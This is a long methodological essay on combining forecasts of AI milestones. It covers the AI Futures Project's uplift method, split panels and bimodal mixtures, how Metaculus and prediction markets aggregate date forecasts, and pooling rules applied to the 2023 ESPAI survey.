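In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and changed the method. Its model projects the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and requires an estimate of how much is needed for an automated coder. The forecasters now estimate this amount from three measures: the length of coding task that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster sets weights for the three by judgment, and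 the model mixes the resulting dates. Uplift gets the most weight because it has the clearest level corresponding to an automated coder.

The Project also gives a simple version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is U now, must reach U*, and U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are 2 for U, 20 for U* and 5 months for D. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028. If AI now speeds up programmers by only 4%, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible figure, it would take 44 months.

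The older method, based on task length, was more fragile. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Changing only the parameter that controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model has eight parameters.

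### Weights without outcomes

None of these weights comes from the formulas for model averaging or stacking, because the event hasn't happened. Waiting would provide little evidence about the weights. If transformative AI did not arrive by the end of 2030, updating on that would lower Epoch AI's weight on biological anchors from 50% to 49%.

Results on quantities that will be known sooner, such as benchmark scores, may not show which models are more accurate either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a contest in which 413 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

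Frequent changes to the models make past performance even less useful. Bowman, Silk and colleagues found that equal weights could beat fitted ones after a model changed (*Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, 2020). They suggest running the latest version on past data. This would also be a fair test for AI models if their builders hadn't already tuned them to those data.

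### Models counted twice

Epoch AI's two groups of forecasts overlap because Cotra's personal forecast, in the judgement-based group, uses an updated version of biological anchors. Staff who gave weight to her forecast also tended to give weight to biological anchors. Averaging all ten forecasts would have counted that model at least twice. A simple remedy is to give each family of models a total weight first and then divide that weight among the models in the family.

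Agreement can mislead for the same reason. Kokotajlo was struck that the AI Futures Project's three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three used the same model of compute growth to convert those inputs into dates. If the errors of three equally good estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the estimates together provide as much information as about 1.2 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.8)).

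### Different events under one name

The whole brain emulation model forecasts when brain simulation becomes feasible, but transformative AI could come earlier by another route. The model's 88% probability by 2100 is therefore not a probability of transformative AI by then, although Epoch AI's mixture uses it as one. This does little harm because the model's weight is only 0.03. Averaging the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder with METR's date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development would matter more, because the two forecasts are for different events.

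If one milestone has to come before another, the analyst can forecast the gap between them and simulate the later date by drawing a date for the earlier milestone, drawing a gap, and adding the two. If the same factors drive both the earlier date and the gap, the distribution of the gap should depend on the date drawn. Even without a forecast of the gap, the later milestone's CDF can't exceed the earlier one's at any date.

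### What no model includes

Mixing models widens the forecast only to the extent that the models disagree. The AI Futures Project's forecasters therefore adjust the output by hand. With one forecaster's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown factors, and lowered the probabilities to 60% and 80%.

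Expressing such an adjustment as a judged mixture shows what it implies. Giving the model 80% of the weight, and the other 20% to a fallback curve that reaches 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, produces the same figures. A reader can then ask whether 20% is a large enough chance that the model is wrong, given that it describes something that has never happened. If the model and the fallback curve had equal weight, the figures would be 45% by 2030 and 65% by 2035.

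## Deciding what to do when forecasters fall into camps

When some forecasters expect an event soon and the rest expect it much later, averaging their probabilities can produce a distribution with two peaks. Suppose half a panel forecasts a normal curve centred on 2035 and the other half one centred on 2065, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. The probability average has a peak near each of those dates. The quantile average is a single normal curve centred on 2050. It gives a 38% chance that the event happens between 2045 and 2055, although each camp gives only a 14% chance.

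### When two camps make two peaks

An equally weighted mixture of two normal curves with the same spread has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) traces this result to work from the 1950s and 1960s. It holds because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. When the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their average has a valley there. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) shows that, with centres at −a and a and a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative of the mixture at the midpoint is a positive number times a² − 1.

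Camps of unequal size have to be further apart. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* shows that there are two peaks only if the weight lies between two limits. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, the smaller camp's weight must exceed p, where

ln((1 − p)/p) = d√(d² − 4)/2 + 2 ln x, with x = (d − √(d² − 4))/2.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Smaller camp's weight must exceed | Depth of the valley if the camps are equal |
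|---|---|---|
| 2 | No second peak at any weight | None |
| 2.5 | 38% | 13% below the peaks |
| 3 | 19% | 36% below the peaks |
| 4 | 1.3% | 73% below the peaks |

A single peak in the combined distribution doesn't rule out camps. Two equal groups centred on 2035 and 2053 would blend into one peak if each had a spread of 10 years.

The number of peaks also depends on the scale. Carla's and Dan's medians of 5 and 40 years are 2.6 standard deviations apart in log years, so their mixture has two peaks on that scale, but it has only one in ordinary years. Converting to ordinary years divides the density at each date by the number of years until that date, which affects the number of peaks in the same way as cutting Dan's weight from a half to a ninth. The chance of the event in any given period is the same on both scales, so describing a split panel by these chances is safer than describing it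 by its peaks.

### Whether to keep the peaks

Keeping both peaks makes the most sense when the camps hold rival theories and one of them is right. The valley between the peaks should then be kept, because the event is unlikely in those years under both theories. Keeping the camps separate also lets an analyst reweight them as time passes, which isn't possible once they are merged into one curve. In the 2035/2065 example, if the event hasn't happened by 2045, the weight on the early camp should fall from 50% to 14%.

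But a gap between groups of answers can come from how the survey asked its questions. An analyst who mixed ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL answers could mistake a difference in wording for two schools of thought. The gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers can mislead in the same way.

Forecasters may also hold similar beliefs but summarize them differently. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that much disagreement about AI dates comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, has a median of 2030, and leaves a 10% chance for dates after 2050. Three people who shared that forecast could give very different answers if a survey asked each for one date.

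Finally, some uses call for a single date, and the best one depends on how much harm an error does. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best choice is the mean, which is 2050 under both kinds of averaging. If a plan works only when its date is within five years of the event, then under the mixture a plan set for 2035 or 2065 has a 19% chance of success, compared with 14% for one set for 2050.

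An analyst can collect evidence on why a panel is split.

| Check | Sign of rival theories | Sign of wording or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assign question wordings at random | Both camps appear under every wording | Each wording has its own cluster |
| Ask the same people again | They stay in their camps | Many switch |
| Ask for reasons | The camps name different causes | The reasons are much the same |
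| Ask each camp to assume the other's theory | The dates move together | The gap remains |

In LEAP, participants forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and when asked again nine months later, 74% were within one level of their original forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This suggests more than random noise, but the evidence is weak because expert forecasts averaged about 8 both times and many people could have swapped answers with each other without moving a full level.

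### The split over full automation of labor

The clearest sign of camps in AI forecasts comes from Adamczewski, who plotted the probabilities that ESPAI respondents' fitted curves gave for particular years. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed one big cluster near 0 and another near 1, which he calls extreme polarization. Most respondents were nearly certain that FAOL would happen by 2500. HLMI answers followed the same general pattern, but without a strong split in any year.

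But forecasters' probabilities can cluster even when their dates don't. Suppose their medians follow a single bell curve, so there are no camps, and each forecaster's own distribution is also a bell curve. The histogram of their probabilities that the event happens by the panel's central year is flat if the medians are spread as widely as each forecaster's own distribution. If the medians are spread more widely, the histogram is U-shaped, because most forecasters think the event will almost certainly have happened by then or almost certainly won't have.

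This could explain the contrast between the milestones. In the fixed-probability format, the median 90% answer was 2.5 times the median 10% answer for FAOL and ten times for HLMI, so a typical FAOL respondent gave a much narrower range in relative terms. The middle 70% of respondents put their 50% dates between 20 and 200 years away for FAOL and between 7 and 50 for HLMI. If disagreement between respondents and each respondent's own uncertainty are both lognormal, the disagreement is about 3.1 times a typical respondent's uncertainty for FAOL and 1.1 times for HLMI. Even without camps, about 68% of a panel's FAOL probabilities for the central year would then be below 10% or above 90%, compared with 22% for HLMI.

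Question format probably adds to the FAOL split. In the fixed-year half, at least 85% of respondents gave a chance of 60% or less within 50 years, so few of them can belong to a cluster near 1 in the 2070s. But respondents also disagree within the fixed-probability half, where at least 15% reached a 90% chance within 35 years and at least another 15% didn't reach 10% for a century. Opinion overall may still form one wide spread rather than two separate camps.

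### What the variance shares can tell us

Another measure of disagreement is the share of a pooled distribution's variance that comes from differences between forecasters. Murphy and colleagues put that share at 51% for LEAP.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for economists' and AI experts' forecasts of the US economy. The table shows the share that came from differences between forecasters.

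| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 27% |
| Labour force participation | 14% | 52% |
| Median household income | 9% | 33% |
| Unemployment | 15% | 28% |
| Wealth inequality | 16% | 19% |

The experts disagreed more about 2050 than about 2030 on every outcome. They also forecast each outcome under rapid AI progress and under slower progress, so Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects. Disagreement about the effects mattered more, since differences in the probability experts gave to rapid progress accounted for less than 1% of the variance in every row. Sorting these experts into a fast-AI camp and a slow-AI camp would therefore explain little of their disagreement about the economy.

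The two studies' shares aren't directly comparable, because the studies asked about different quantities and fitted different curves. Neither share shows whether a panel has camps, since one wide spread of opinion can produce the same figure as two distant groups. But a share can rule out some cases. For two equal camps whose normal curves have the same width, the share from disagreement is d²/(d² + 4), where d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations of either curve. This share passes 50% exactly when the combined curve gains a second peak. If the panel forecasting GDP growth in 2030 were split this way, the centres would be only 0.9 standard deviations apart, far too close for two peaks.

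### When one person expects "soon or much later"

A single forecaster can also have a divided forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity updated in October 2026, argues that AGI will either arrive by about 2028–2032 or become much less likely in any given year. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. More computing power and more researchers drive AI progress. The compute available for AI is growing threefold a year.
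2. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so they can't keep growing by taking a larger share. After 2029, the supply of chip-making machines might limit growth in compute to about 50% a year.
3. The research workforce can't keep doubling every one to three years, because the supply of talent will run out.
4. Unless AI takes over enough of the research by then, or earns enough to pay for its own expansion, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

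Suppose a forecaster thinks each tenfold increase in compute has a 16% chance of being the one that produces AGI. If compute triples each year, a year covers 0.48 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the chance of AGI is about 7.6% a year. If compute grows by 50% a year, a year covers only 0.18 of a tenfold increase, and the chance falls to 2.8%.

On its own, this drop produces an early peak and a long tail. A second peak requires the yearly chance to rise again. That could happen if the forecaster thinks the most likely compute requirement is still several tenfold increases away when growth slows, or if there is another route to AGI with its own timetable. In the online discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*, one person expects a bump within two decades if deep learning is enough, and perhaps another from whole brain simulation, but none from a major scientific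 breakthrough, because that could come at any time.

Others have made the argument too. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the heading "It's this decade or bust" in his essay *Situational Awareness*, according to Rose-Hulman's class slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). Ord reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said an illustrative curve by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pretty much matched his own uncertainty, with a median of 2032.

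One reply is that the bottlenecks may ease. 80,000 Hours itself notes that trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for more chip factories and much more expensive electricity. It also expects any slowdown to be gradual, and very roughly gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, 30% of it arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else.

A different reply is that slower growth makes the middle decades the most likely time. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil extrapolates the revenue of the chip designer NVIDIA to the level he associates with automating remote work. Revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it grew exponentially, but would take centuries if it continued the roughly linear growth seen since early 2023, which he considers too pessimistic. Ord gives Erdil's median as 2045, which falls in the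 years that a "this decade or much later" forecast treats as unlikely.

Some forecasters think current AI lacks ideas needed for AGI, which can make their yearly chance of AGI rise over time instead of fall. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues against treating AGI within ten years as extremely likely. His earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years and 40–45% over the following 45. That averages 0.2–1% a year at first and about 1% a year afterwards.

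Ord thinks everyone should have a broad forecast with one early peak and a long tail. He points out that the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil all had this shape and overlapped a good deal despite their different medians. He suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. Averaging the probabilities of these well-known "short" and "long" forecasters therefore gives something closer to one wide hump than to two separate peaks.

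### A procedure for a divided panel

1. Plot every forecaster's curve, then make a histogram of their 50% dates using the logarithm of the wait. A histogram of probabilities for one year can look split when the dates aren't.
2. Test whether there are really two clusters. Fit one bell curve to the log dates, then a mixture of two, and compare how well each predicts forecasters left out of the fit. Small panels often look divided by chance, so simulate panels of the same size from the single curve and count how many favour two clusters as strongly.
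3. Compare the camps by question format, definition of the event and profession. Profession explained little in LEAP, where Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals.
4. Read the forecasters' reasons, and ask each camp what date it would give if the other's theory were true.
5. If the split survives these checks, pool each camp separately and then average the camps' probabilities. Quantile averaging can be reasonable inside a camp whose members share a theory and differ mainly by noise. The weights between camps should reflect how likely each theory is, which may differ from its share of the panel.
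6. Publish the camps' distributions next to the pooled one, with the weights.

If the early camp in the opening example had 60% of the weight, the published table might look like this:

| | Early camp (60%) | Late camp (40%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2035 | 50% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance by 2050 | 93% | 7% | 59% |
| Chance by 2065 | 99.9% | 50% | 80% |
| Median | 2035 | 2065 | 2044 |

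The pooled median is a poor headline figure here because it moves from 2050 with equal weights to 2056 if the late camp gets 60%. Reporting each camp's figures separately also helps a planner who cares more about one case than the other. One commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* accepts a wide distribution but still favours preparing for early dates, arguing that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI comes early.

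## Reading combined forecasts from platforms and markets

The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes a combined distribution for each question about a date or quantity, and prediction markets publish prices that imply one. To use either, the reader needs to know how it was produced and what it leaves out.

### How Metaculus forecasters draw a curve

Metaculus users set sliders under a chart to build a curve from between one and five bell-shaped logistic components. If component k has weight πₖ, centre μₖ and width sₖ, the forecaster's CDF is

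F(x) = Σ πₖ / (1 + exp(−(x − μₖ)/sₖ)).

A forecaster who expects an event either soon or much later might put 40% of the weight on a component centred on 2032 with a width of 1 year, and 60% on one centred on 2060 with a width of 8 years. This gives a 45% chance that the event happens by 2040 and a median of 2047, which lies between the two peaks.

It also gives a 99.6% chance by 2100, which the forecaster may not have intended. If the question's range ends in 2100, a closed bound forces the other 0.4% inside the range, while an open bound lets forecasters leave some probability beyond it. To give "later or never" a 20% chance, they can move a component to the far right and adjust its weight until the table below the chart shows 20% beyond the bound. Metaculus scores an outcome outside the range as a yes-or-no question, so the shape of the curve there doesn't affect the score.

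Metaculus stores each curve as 201 heights at fixed points. According to its technical documentation, at least 0.1% of the probability must lie beyond each open bound, and the curve must rise by at least 0.005 percentage points at each of its 200 steps. So every forecaster has to spread at least 1% of their probability across the whole range, including any part they consider impossible.

Combined forecasts can put much more than 1% of their probability on impossible values. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) studied 1,275 Metaculus forecasts from 442 people and combined them by averaging densities with equal weights. A week before the deadline for a question about total cases in Canada, the combined 10% quantile was 38 cases, although Canada had already reported 260. On a question about the number of affected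 countries, one forecaster complained that about 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers. McAndrew and colleagues suggest letting people choose the range of possible values before they draw a curve.

With date questions, the impossible values are dates that have already passed. Suppose a published curve gives 6% by today and 30% by the end of 2030, and the event hasn't happened. The chance by the end of 2030 should then be (30 − 6)/(100 − 6), or about 26%.

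### Which forecasts count, and for how long

Metaculus's published curve, the Community Prediction, uses only each person's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of forecast n is proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast gets about 5% of the weight, the newest ten get 43% and the oldest fifty together get less than 4%. According to Metaculus's FAQ, it therefore takes about √N new or updated forecasts to move the prediction substantially on a question with N forecasters.

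The platform also expires a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless its author updates or reaffirms it. That is about five weeks on a one-year question but four years on a 40-year question. A long-running date question can therefore include forecasts that predate several generations of AI models, although these get little weight if many people have forecast since.

Withdrawals can move the Community Prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. In the FAQ's example of a yes-or-no question, Alex predicts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

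The forecasts aren't independent. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't sway everyone else, but later forecasters can usually see and copy it. Some of the agreement on an old question may come from this copying.

### Whether the curves are averaged

Metaculus describes the Community Prediction as a median weighted by recency. That description is clear enough for a yes-or-no question. For a date or quantity, its FAQ gives the weights but doesn't specify whether the system takes the mean or the median of the heights of the forecasters' probability curves at each point. The two can differ widely where a few forecasts give much higher probabilities than the rest.

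There is some evidence for the mean. McAndrew and colleagues, who included several Metaculus staff, describe combining curves on the platform's range questions as a weighted average of densities, and say the weights could be based on recency. But they tested their own combination, with equal weights, so their paper doesn't show for certain how the published curve is made.

The code for the Metaculus website is public, and an analyst can also use downloaded forecasts to test whether the published curve is a weighted mean or a weighted median. The test is to calculate both from the heights of all the forecasters' curves at one date and see which matches the published curve. A date on which forecasters disagree strongly works best, since otherwise the mean and median will be too close to tell apart.

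### How well the curves have scored

Metaculus once compared its Community Prediction with its Metaculus Prediction on 88 resolved AI questions about dates and quantities. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and then *extremized* the combined forecast, making it more confident. The first column below shows the CRPS on these questions, with each question's range rescaled to a length of one. The second shows the Brier score, or squared error, on 64 yes-or-no AI questions. Lower is better in both.

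| | Dates and quantities | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.096 | 0.207 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.172 | 0.250 |

On a question covering 50 years, a CRPS of 0.096 corresponds to 4.8 years, compared with 8.6 years for a flat forecast over the whole range.

The weighted and extremized version did better on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on dates and quantities. Metaculus noted that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the range questions where it did worst, and that extremizing increased the overconfidence. A correction that works for single probabilities may therefore make whole distributions less accurate, even on the same platform and subject. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

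These scores are weak evidence of how accurate AGI date forecasts are. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across AI questions, which cover company funding, research topics and hardware, among other things, doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question.

### When the median hides a much larger mean

Metaculus usually displays the median of the combined curve. Some users object that on questions with a logarithmic scale, such as the number of infections in an epidemic, the median can be several times smaller than the mean, and that someone planning for the expected number of cases needs the mean.

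Suppose the combined forecast is lognormal, with a median of 250,000 infections and a log standard deviation of 2. The mean is the median times e^(2²/2), or about 1.8 million, and there is a 10% chance of more than 3.2 million. Someone who plans for the headline figure of 250,000 will have prepared for about a seventh of the mean.

But the mean depends mostly on the upper tail, which forecasters may hardly have thought about. In this example, 64% of the mean comes from the top 5% of outcomes, while the chart marks only the median and the 25% and 75% quantiles. A single logistic component on a log scale with the same quartiles has no finite mean unless the question's range cuts it off. The mean is about 0.8 million if the range stops at 10 million infections and about 3.7 million if it stops at 1 billion, while the median rises only from 223,000 to 249,000.

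People may not intend the long tails they submit. McAndrew and colleagues found that individual forecasts on log-scale questions were strongly skewed towards high values, although they looked reasonable on the logarithmic chart. The long tails probably improved the scores, because most people underestimated the outbreak and the tails covered the actual outcome. However, the log-scale questions were all about case counts and the others about numbers of countries or US states, so the subject could explain some of the difference. The researchers propose asking the same questions on both scales, assigned at random.

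The median is still a sensible headline figure because extreme forecasts have little effect on it. For a quantity with a long upper tail, the platform could also show the mean and the share of it that comes from the top 5%.

### Deadlines as separate questions

Metaculus can also ask about a date through a group of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an event will happen before 2028, before 2029 and before 2030. The answers are points on a CDF, but the platform combines the forecasts for each question separately, and forecasters may skip some questions. If three people give 20%, 30% and 40% for 2029, the median is 30%. If only the first two answer for 2030, with 22% and 32%, the median falls to 27%, although both gave the later deadline a higher probability.

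Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%, so the prices of contracts with different deadlines trace the CDF of the event's date. For a quantity, the price of a contract on "more than x" gives one minus the CDF at x.

The next table shows invented prices, in cents, at the start of 2027. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay for the contract, and the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept for it.

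| Event happens by the end of | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Adjusted CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6% |
| 2028 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14% |
| 2029 | 24 | 30 | 27 | 26% |
| 2030 | 22 | 28 | 25 | 26% |
| 2035 | 44 | 56 | 50 | 50% |

The midpoint for 2030 is lower than the one for 2029, which is impossible for a CDF. But nobody can profit from this, because buying the 2030 contract costs 28 cents and selling the 2029 one brings in only 24. The last column replaces both midpoints with their average, which lies between the bid and the ask for each contract. The quotes are compatible with any probability from 0 to 4% that the event happens during 2030, so the repeated value in the last column doesn't show that the probability is zero.

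The curve is less informative about later dates. It puts 24% of the probability between the start of 2031 and the end of 2035 but doesn't show how it is spread across those years. Linear interpolation puts the date by which the event is 40% likely in late 2033, but that date could fall almost anywhere in the five years. The remaining 50% lies in the open range after 2035, which includes "never". If the true probability by the end of 2035 is 44% rather than 50%, the median also falls in that range, and we can't determine it from the prices.

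Some markets sell contracts on separate ranges instead, and the prices of all the ranges should add up to $1. If four ranges trade at 50, 35, 15 and 8 cents, the total is $1.08. Dividing each price by 1.08 gives the last range a probability of 7.4%, while subtracting 2 cents from each gives it 6%. The choice between these methods is arbitrary, but it can matter for a small tail probability.

### What a price averages

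A market has no stated pooling rule, but under simple assumptions its prices amount to probability averaging. Suppose trader i has wealth wᵢ, gives the event probability pᵢ, and bets so as to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. At price π, the number of contracts they want is

wᵢ(pᵢ − π) / (π(1 − π)),

where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales have to balance, so these amounts add up to zero across traders, which gives

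π = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Carla and Dan gave 81% and 4% for an event within 10 years. If Carla has $3,000 and Dan has $1,000, the contract should trade at 62 cents. With equal wealth, it should trade at 42. As contracts pay out, money moves to the traders who gave higher probabilities to what happened. Their weights in the average therefore increase, in the way needed to make probability averaging consistent with updating.

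Real traders don't all bet this way. Many never trade on a given question, and a rich trader who understands AI poorly could dominate a small market. The formula also leaves out trading costs, which are especially important for distant dates.

### Fees and the cost of waiting

Money tied up in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within ten years, the event would come after about five years if it came at all, the platform pays no interest, and savings earn 4% a year. To expect a better return than savings, a buyer who pays 55 cents and holds the contract until it resolves must believe the event is at least 67% likely. Someone betting against it pays 45 cents, waits the full ten years, and must believe the event is at most 33% likely.

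If everyone's probability is between 33% and 67%, nobody has a reason to trade, and the price can stay at 55 cents wherever their probabilities fall in that range. Traders can sell a contract early, but only if someone else wants to buy it at that point. A platform can narrow the range by paying interest on money in open positions.

The same cost lets small errors persist at the early end of the curve. Suppose the chance of an event within a year is 1% but the contract costs 3 cents. Betting against it costs 97 cents and pays 99 on average, a return of 2%, which is worse than the savings account. A fee of 1 cent would halve the profit. A 3-cent price therefore isn't good evidence that the chance is 3% rather than 1%.

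Prices in the wrong order can persist for this reason too. If someone will pay 27 cents for the 2029 contract and someone else will sell the 2030 contract for 25 cents, a trader can spend 98 cents on a pair of bets that is certain to pay at least $1. But a 2% profit isn't worth a wait of up to three years when savings pay 4% a year.

### Markets for a whole curve

A market can keep its probabilities in order by trading all the dates together. One design uses the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, divides the dates into n periods. If traders hold qᵢ contracts on period i, the price of that period is

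pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b),

where b controls how much money it takes to move the prices. The prices always add up to one, so the implied CDF can never fall.

Suppose there are ten periods at 10% each and b is $100. A trader who thinks the event will come early buys 50 contracts on each of the first three periods for about $18 in total. The combined probability of those three periods rises from 30% to 41%, and each of the other seven falls from 10% to 8.4%. The trader receives $50 if the event comes in one of the first three periods.

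This design also ties a trader's profit to the logarithmic score. A trader who changes the probability of the period that turns out to be right from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p), which is b times the improvement in the score, so a trader who makes the score worse loses money.

Dividing the range into more periods increases the market maker's possible loss. Starting from equal prices, the market maker can lose up to b ln n with n periods. If b is $100, that is $230 with ten periods and $530 with 200. The possible loss grows without limit as the periods become shorter, so a continuous market needs a different rule or some limit on how sharply traders can concentrate the curve. For dates decades away, monthly periods would add little.

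### Why two sites' AGI dates may differ

Two sites can show different median dates for AGI even if their forecasters hold the same beliefs. One reason is that their questions can define its arrival differently. A Metaculus question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while LEAP asks when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. A company might keep a system secret for a year before announcing it, and a panel might take several more years to agree that it is AGI.

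The question's bounds can matter even more. Metaculus's older range questions all had closed bounds, but newer ones can have open bounds. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040, 50% by 2048 and 80% by 2100. With an open bound at 2100, the median is 2048. With a closed bound, the forecaster has to put all the probability before 2100. If they scale it up in proportion, the chance by 2040 rises from 40% to 50%, so the median becomes 2040. Someone comparing an old question with a new one could then conclude that forecasters expected AGI eight years later than before, even though nobody had changed their mind.

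It is safer to compare the chance of AGI by a particular year, after multiplying the closed question's figure by the probability that AGI comes before 2100. That probability has to come from another source because the closed question doesn't include it.

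## Working through a case: survey forecasts of when AI will automate all work

Answers to the 2023 ESPAI have led to very different headline dates. The survey gives machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and got a median of 2073. These medians differ mostly because the milestone is worded differently, while the choice of pooling rule mainly affects the early and late dates.

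### From answers to published curves

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers, offering $50 for taking part. About 18,500 of the emails arrived, and 15% of the researchers who received one answered. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which left 1,714 usable sets of answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Across all the milestone questions, Grace and colleagues discarded at most 8% of the answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time.

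They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities at each year. Adamczewski reran this method and got these dates:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The year 2843 results from averaging probabilities when some respondents expect an extremely long wait. If 15% of respondents give FAOL almost no chance by some year, the other 85% have to average 94% for the whole panel to reach 80%. In the fixed-probability half, at least 15% of respondents thought it would take five centuries or more for the chance of FAOL to reach 90%. The date depends heavily on the tails of the fitted curves, because it lies 820 years after the survey and the fixed-year questions covered only the next 50. It is reasonable to conclude that the average stays below 80% for a very long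 time, but the specific year is not reliable.

### Why the FAOL median is 2110 or 2116

Adamczewski's FAOL median is six years earlier than the published one, and he doesn't explain the difference. The original analysis relied on someone running parts of several notebooks by hand in an undocumented order, so he rewrote all the code. The most likely cause is therefore small differences in data cleaning or curve fitting. Grace and colleagues report a similar earlier case, in which minor changes to code and cleaning moved the 2022 survey's HLMI median from 2059 to 2060.

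Small differences in probability have a larger effect on the FAOL median because the FAOL curve is flatter. The averaged probability takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, and it climbs even more slowly afterwards. A change of three points or less is enough to move the median by six years. The FAOL median also differed by six years between respondents who had published at the survey's two original conferences and those who had published only at the four new ones, compared with three months for HLMI.

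### Changing only the pooling rule

Adamczewski next kept the gamma curves but replaced probability averaging with median pooling. For HLMI, FAOL and all four of the individual occupations he plotted, the median-pooled curve starts below the average and later rises above it, so early dates become later, late dates become earlier, and the forecast becomes narrower.

In the early years, most respondents give low probabilities, and a minority with high ones pulls the average up. In the fixed-year answers, which need no curve fitting, the average chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, but the median was 2%. In later years, a minority of doubters pulls the average down. By 2500, a majority consider FAOL almost certain, so the median-pooled curve must pass 80% before then, centuries earlier than 2843.

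The 50% dates change much less. Adamczewski notes that using median pooling with curves that match every answer exactly gives 50% dates for the two milestones very similar to the published ones. As we saw earlier, the choice of curve has little effect on the pooled result.

He prefers median pooling because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years, but he has "very low" confidence that it improves on averaging. The choice matters for anyone planning for the next 20 years, because a 12% chance of FAOL might justify preparations that a 2% chance would not. The median gives no weight to how confident the early minority is.

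### Rules that fail on these answers

Averaging the years at each probability doesn't work here because the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years. For HLMI, the mean answer for a 90% chance was 457,000 years. Just four "never" answers among the 875 people in the fixed-probability half would be enough to produce that mean.

The geometric mean of years is less sensitive. If the other answers had a geometric mean of 50 years, four answers of 100 million years would raise the result by only about 7%. But if "never" means an infinite wait, the geometric mean is infinite too. Adamczewski also ran into numerical problems with this rule and didn't use it.

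The geometric mean of odds fails because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. As we saw earlier, one such value overrides everyone else's. Rounding also adds a bias towards early dates. A computer can distinguish a probability of 10^-18 from zero, but it usually rounds 1 − 10^-18 to exactly 1, so extreme confidence that the event will happen is rounded to certainty sooner than equally extreme doubt is.

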